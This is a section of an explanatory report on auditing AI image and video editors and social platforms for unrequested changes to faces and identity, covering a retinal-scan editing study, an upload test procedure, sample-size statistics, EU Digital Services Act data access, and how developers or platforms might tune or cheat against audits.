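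Researchers compared three methods of editing eye scans and checked whether the edits preserved the patient's identity. They used software trained to recognise individual eyes to test whether each edited scan still matched its original, and a second program to test whether its prediction of the patient's sex stayed the same. They also compared each edit with how that eye had changed over time. Four clinically trained readers each judged 240 pairs of scans, 60 for each method and 60 of real scans, without knowing which method had made an edit. In each set of 60, half the pairs came from the same eye and half from different eyes.

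All three methods produced realistic scans and had similar success in showing the requested stage. But when the researchers chose the settings for one of them, SDEdit, based only on realism and success, readers judged its edits to show a different eye more often than the same one. With the other two methods, readers recognized the same eye about as well as they did in real pairs. SDEdit preserved the eye better when the researchers also considered identity in choosing its settings, with little loss of realism or success.

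Like these scans, an edited portrait can look real and show what the user asked for but depict someone else. The study's rates don't apply to portraits, though, because macular degeneration can affect much of the retina, so the editors had to change large parts of each scan, while most portrait edits can leave the face alone. The study also used an adapted medical image generator rather than commercial photo editors.

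A portrait audit is harder in one respect because standard face recognition does not use skin marks, whereas Posada and colleagues could train their software on the details that distinguish one retina from another. Their precaution against software mistakes is still worth copying. They counted only cases in which the software had correctly matched two real scans of the same eye.

### Auditing a platform

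YouTube's changes to Shorts came to light because musicians happened to look closely at their own videos. A planned test would go like this:

1. Prepare photos and short videos that contain faces, freckles, small print, guitar strings and deliberate grain, along with charts of sharp edges. Keep exact copies.
2. Upload them from many ordinary accounts on different devices, some with enhancement switched off.
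3. Retrieve what viewers receive, using separate accounts, soon after posting and again some days later.
4. Line up each retrieved copy with its original by matching the frames and correcting for resizing and small shifts.
5. Compress the originals on the auditor's own computer as the platform would, and compare these control copies with the platform's.

If the platform's copies consistently differ from the control copies, something other than compression, such as smoothing or sharpening, is probably responsible. If the platform signs an edit history, the auditor can check whether the history lists that change.

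How auditors retrieve files matters. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026) collected processed pictures from Facebook through the "Download Your Information" function. This was convenient for studying how to trace AI-generated images, but the archive an account owner downloads might not match what other people see.

In *TrueFake*, Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) sent 60,000 images through each of Facebook, X and Telegram, which provides a baseline for ordinary processing. Judging by their error figures, a typical pixel's brightness changed by about four levels out of 255 on Facebook and Telegram and three on X. Facebook varied its JPEG quality between 61 and 92 depending on the image, so auditors need controls at more than one quality setting. X did not alter images of 768 by 768 pixels or smaller, so an auditor who tested only small images would have wrongly concluded that X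 does no processing.

For a rough control, auditors can compress photos at JPEG quality 75 and videos with H.264 at a constant rate factor (CRF) of 23, settings that *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) describes as common defaults for sharing. A higher CRF means stronger compression. In *Bridging the Gap*, Montibeller, Shullani and colleagues (2025) estimate the CRF for each platform. They upload fewer than 50 videos at each resolution, then re-encode the originals to find the lowest CRF that keeps the bitrate (the data used per second) no higher than the platform's.

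This method was designed for training deepfake detectors, and in an audit it can understate how much a platform smooths videos. Noise takes up a lot of data, so a video that the platform has denoised needs a lower bitrate. To match that bitrate, the auditor would compress the noisy original too hard, which would blur the control and make it look more like the platform's smoothed version. Estimating the compression setting from noise-free videos should avoid most of this problem. Uploading the same file with enhancement switched off gives a second control and tests whether the switch works.

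### How many tests are enough?

Suppose an editor passes 300 independent tests, one for each of 300 people. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If an editing tool passes 300 independent tests without a failure, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent, because a tool with a 1 per cent failure rate would have only about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. For n tests without a failure, this upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ n. But a tool that alters one face in every 1,000 would pass the 300-test audit about three times out of four.

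The calculation changes if the 300 edits come from 30 people with ten edits each, because repeated edits of one face aren't independent, as in the study by Seo and colleagues. In the worst case the audit has only 30 independent results, and the upper limit rises to about 10 per cent. For cases in between, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent tests:

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of edits per person and r is the correlation between results for the same person. With ten edits each and a correlation of 0.5, 300 edits give about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the limit is about 5 per cent. Auditors can't estimate r if they find no failures, so it is safer to recruit more people than to run more edits per person.

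Comparing groups requires testing even more people. If the 300 people fall evenly into six skin-tone groups, finding no failures in one group of 50 shows only that its failure rate is below about 6 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent in every group would take about 1,800 people. An outside auditor couldn't confirm that a platform visibly alters fewer than one upload in 100,000, because that would take about 300,000 uploads without a failure. The platform could check this itself by comparing uploads with its output.

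Auditors face another sampling problem when a platform doesn't process all uploads or accounts the same way. YouTube ran its experiment only on selected Shorts. If a platform tries a new filter on 5 per cent of accounts, an auditor needs 59 randomly chosen accounts for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that has it. Fifty uploads from a single account could all go unfiltered because that account may not be in the trial.

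An audit result applies only to the version tested, and companies can replace a model without changing its name. Auditors can rerun a small fixed set of tests every week and repeat the full audit when the results shift. The AI judge may have changed too, so auditors should keep the old outputs and have the judge score them again. If those scores differ from the original ones, a change in the judge explains at least part of the shift.

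### Who could run these audits

Anyone with a paid account and portraits whose subjects have consented could audit a commercial editor, if its terms of use allow it. The company can test far more cheaply and knows when the model changes, but it has an interest in a good result.

Access to platforms is harder to get. The Digital Services Act places extra duties only on listed services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list in August 2026. ChatGPT is listed as a search engine, so it is unclear how far the duties cover its photo editing. The extra duties do not apply to smaller dating apps.

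The Digital Services Act requires listed services to publish yearly risk assessments and pay for independent audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026) built a search tool for these documents, which they describe in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* as lengthy and often hard to understand. The auditors would be well placed to run upload tests, but the law doesn't specifically require them to test photo enhancement.

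The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe two routes to data for researchers under Article 40 of the Act. Researchers who are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can protect the data may study what is publicly accessible on the service. To get non-public data, they must also belong to a research institution, publish their results free of charge and get approval from a national regulator. Both routes are limited to research on systemic risks in the EU. These include harm to privacy, non-discrimination, consumer protection and mental well-being, so a study of unrequested skin lightening could reasonably qualify.

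Non-public data could show which uploads a platform enhanced and with which model. Platforms should also supply documentation such as changelogs, which would help date an unannounced update. But the regulator has 80 working days, or 16 weeks, to decide whether to send the platform a request, and the platform can then ask for amendments, so a short experiment could be over by then. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, some of them about AI features.

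Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers access to data, so it doesn't entitle researchers to upload test files from dozens of accounts, which a platform's terms may forbid. Regulators can request platform data themselves, as van de Kerkhof (2025) notes in *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*. It would probably be most useful for researchers to run small upload tests and for a regulator to demand the platform's internal records when those tests find a problem.

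### Will developers tune to the test?

Developers already train editors on some of these measures. *Edit-GRPO* (2026) rewards an editor for low pixel difference and low perceptual distance outside the edited region. If an audit uses the same scores, a good result may show only that the developer trained the editor on them.

Tuning an editor to an audit's measures isn't necessarily bad. A developer who tunes an editor to leave backgrounds alone makes it better at doing so, and the retinal study found that choosing settings with identity in mind had little downside. Tuning does harm mainly where a measure misses something, as face similarity misses scars, because the rising score then makes the audit look more reassuring than it should.

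Auditors can guard against developers tuning their editors to the test by publishing the method but not the portraits or the exact requests, and by replacing both after each round. They can also test the same editor on an old public set and a new hidden one. If it alters 2 per cent of the public faces and 9 per cent of comparable hidden ones, the developer has probably tuned it to the public set. A company can't contest a result without seeing the pictures, so auditors should release each set after retiring it, if the people shown agree.

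A platform could also cheat deliberately by detecting an auditor's accounts or test charts and switching off its enhancement for them. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars had similar software, which detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Ordinary holiday photos from ordinary accounts are harder to single out, so auditors should use test charts only in addition to them.
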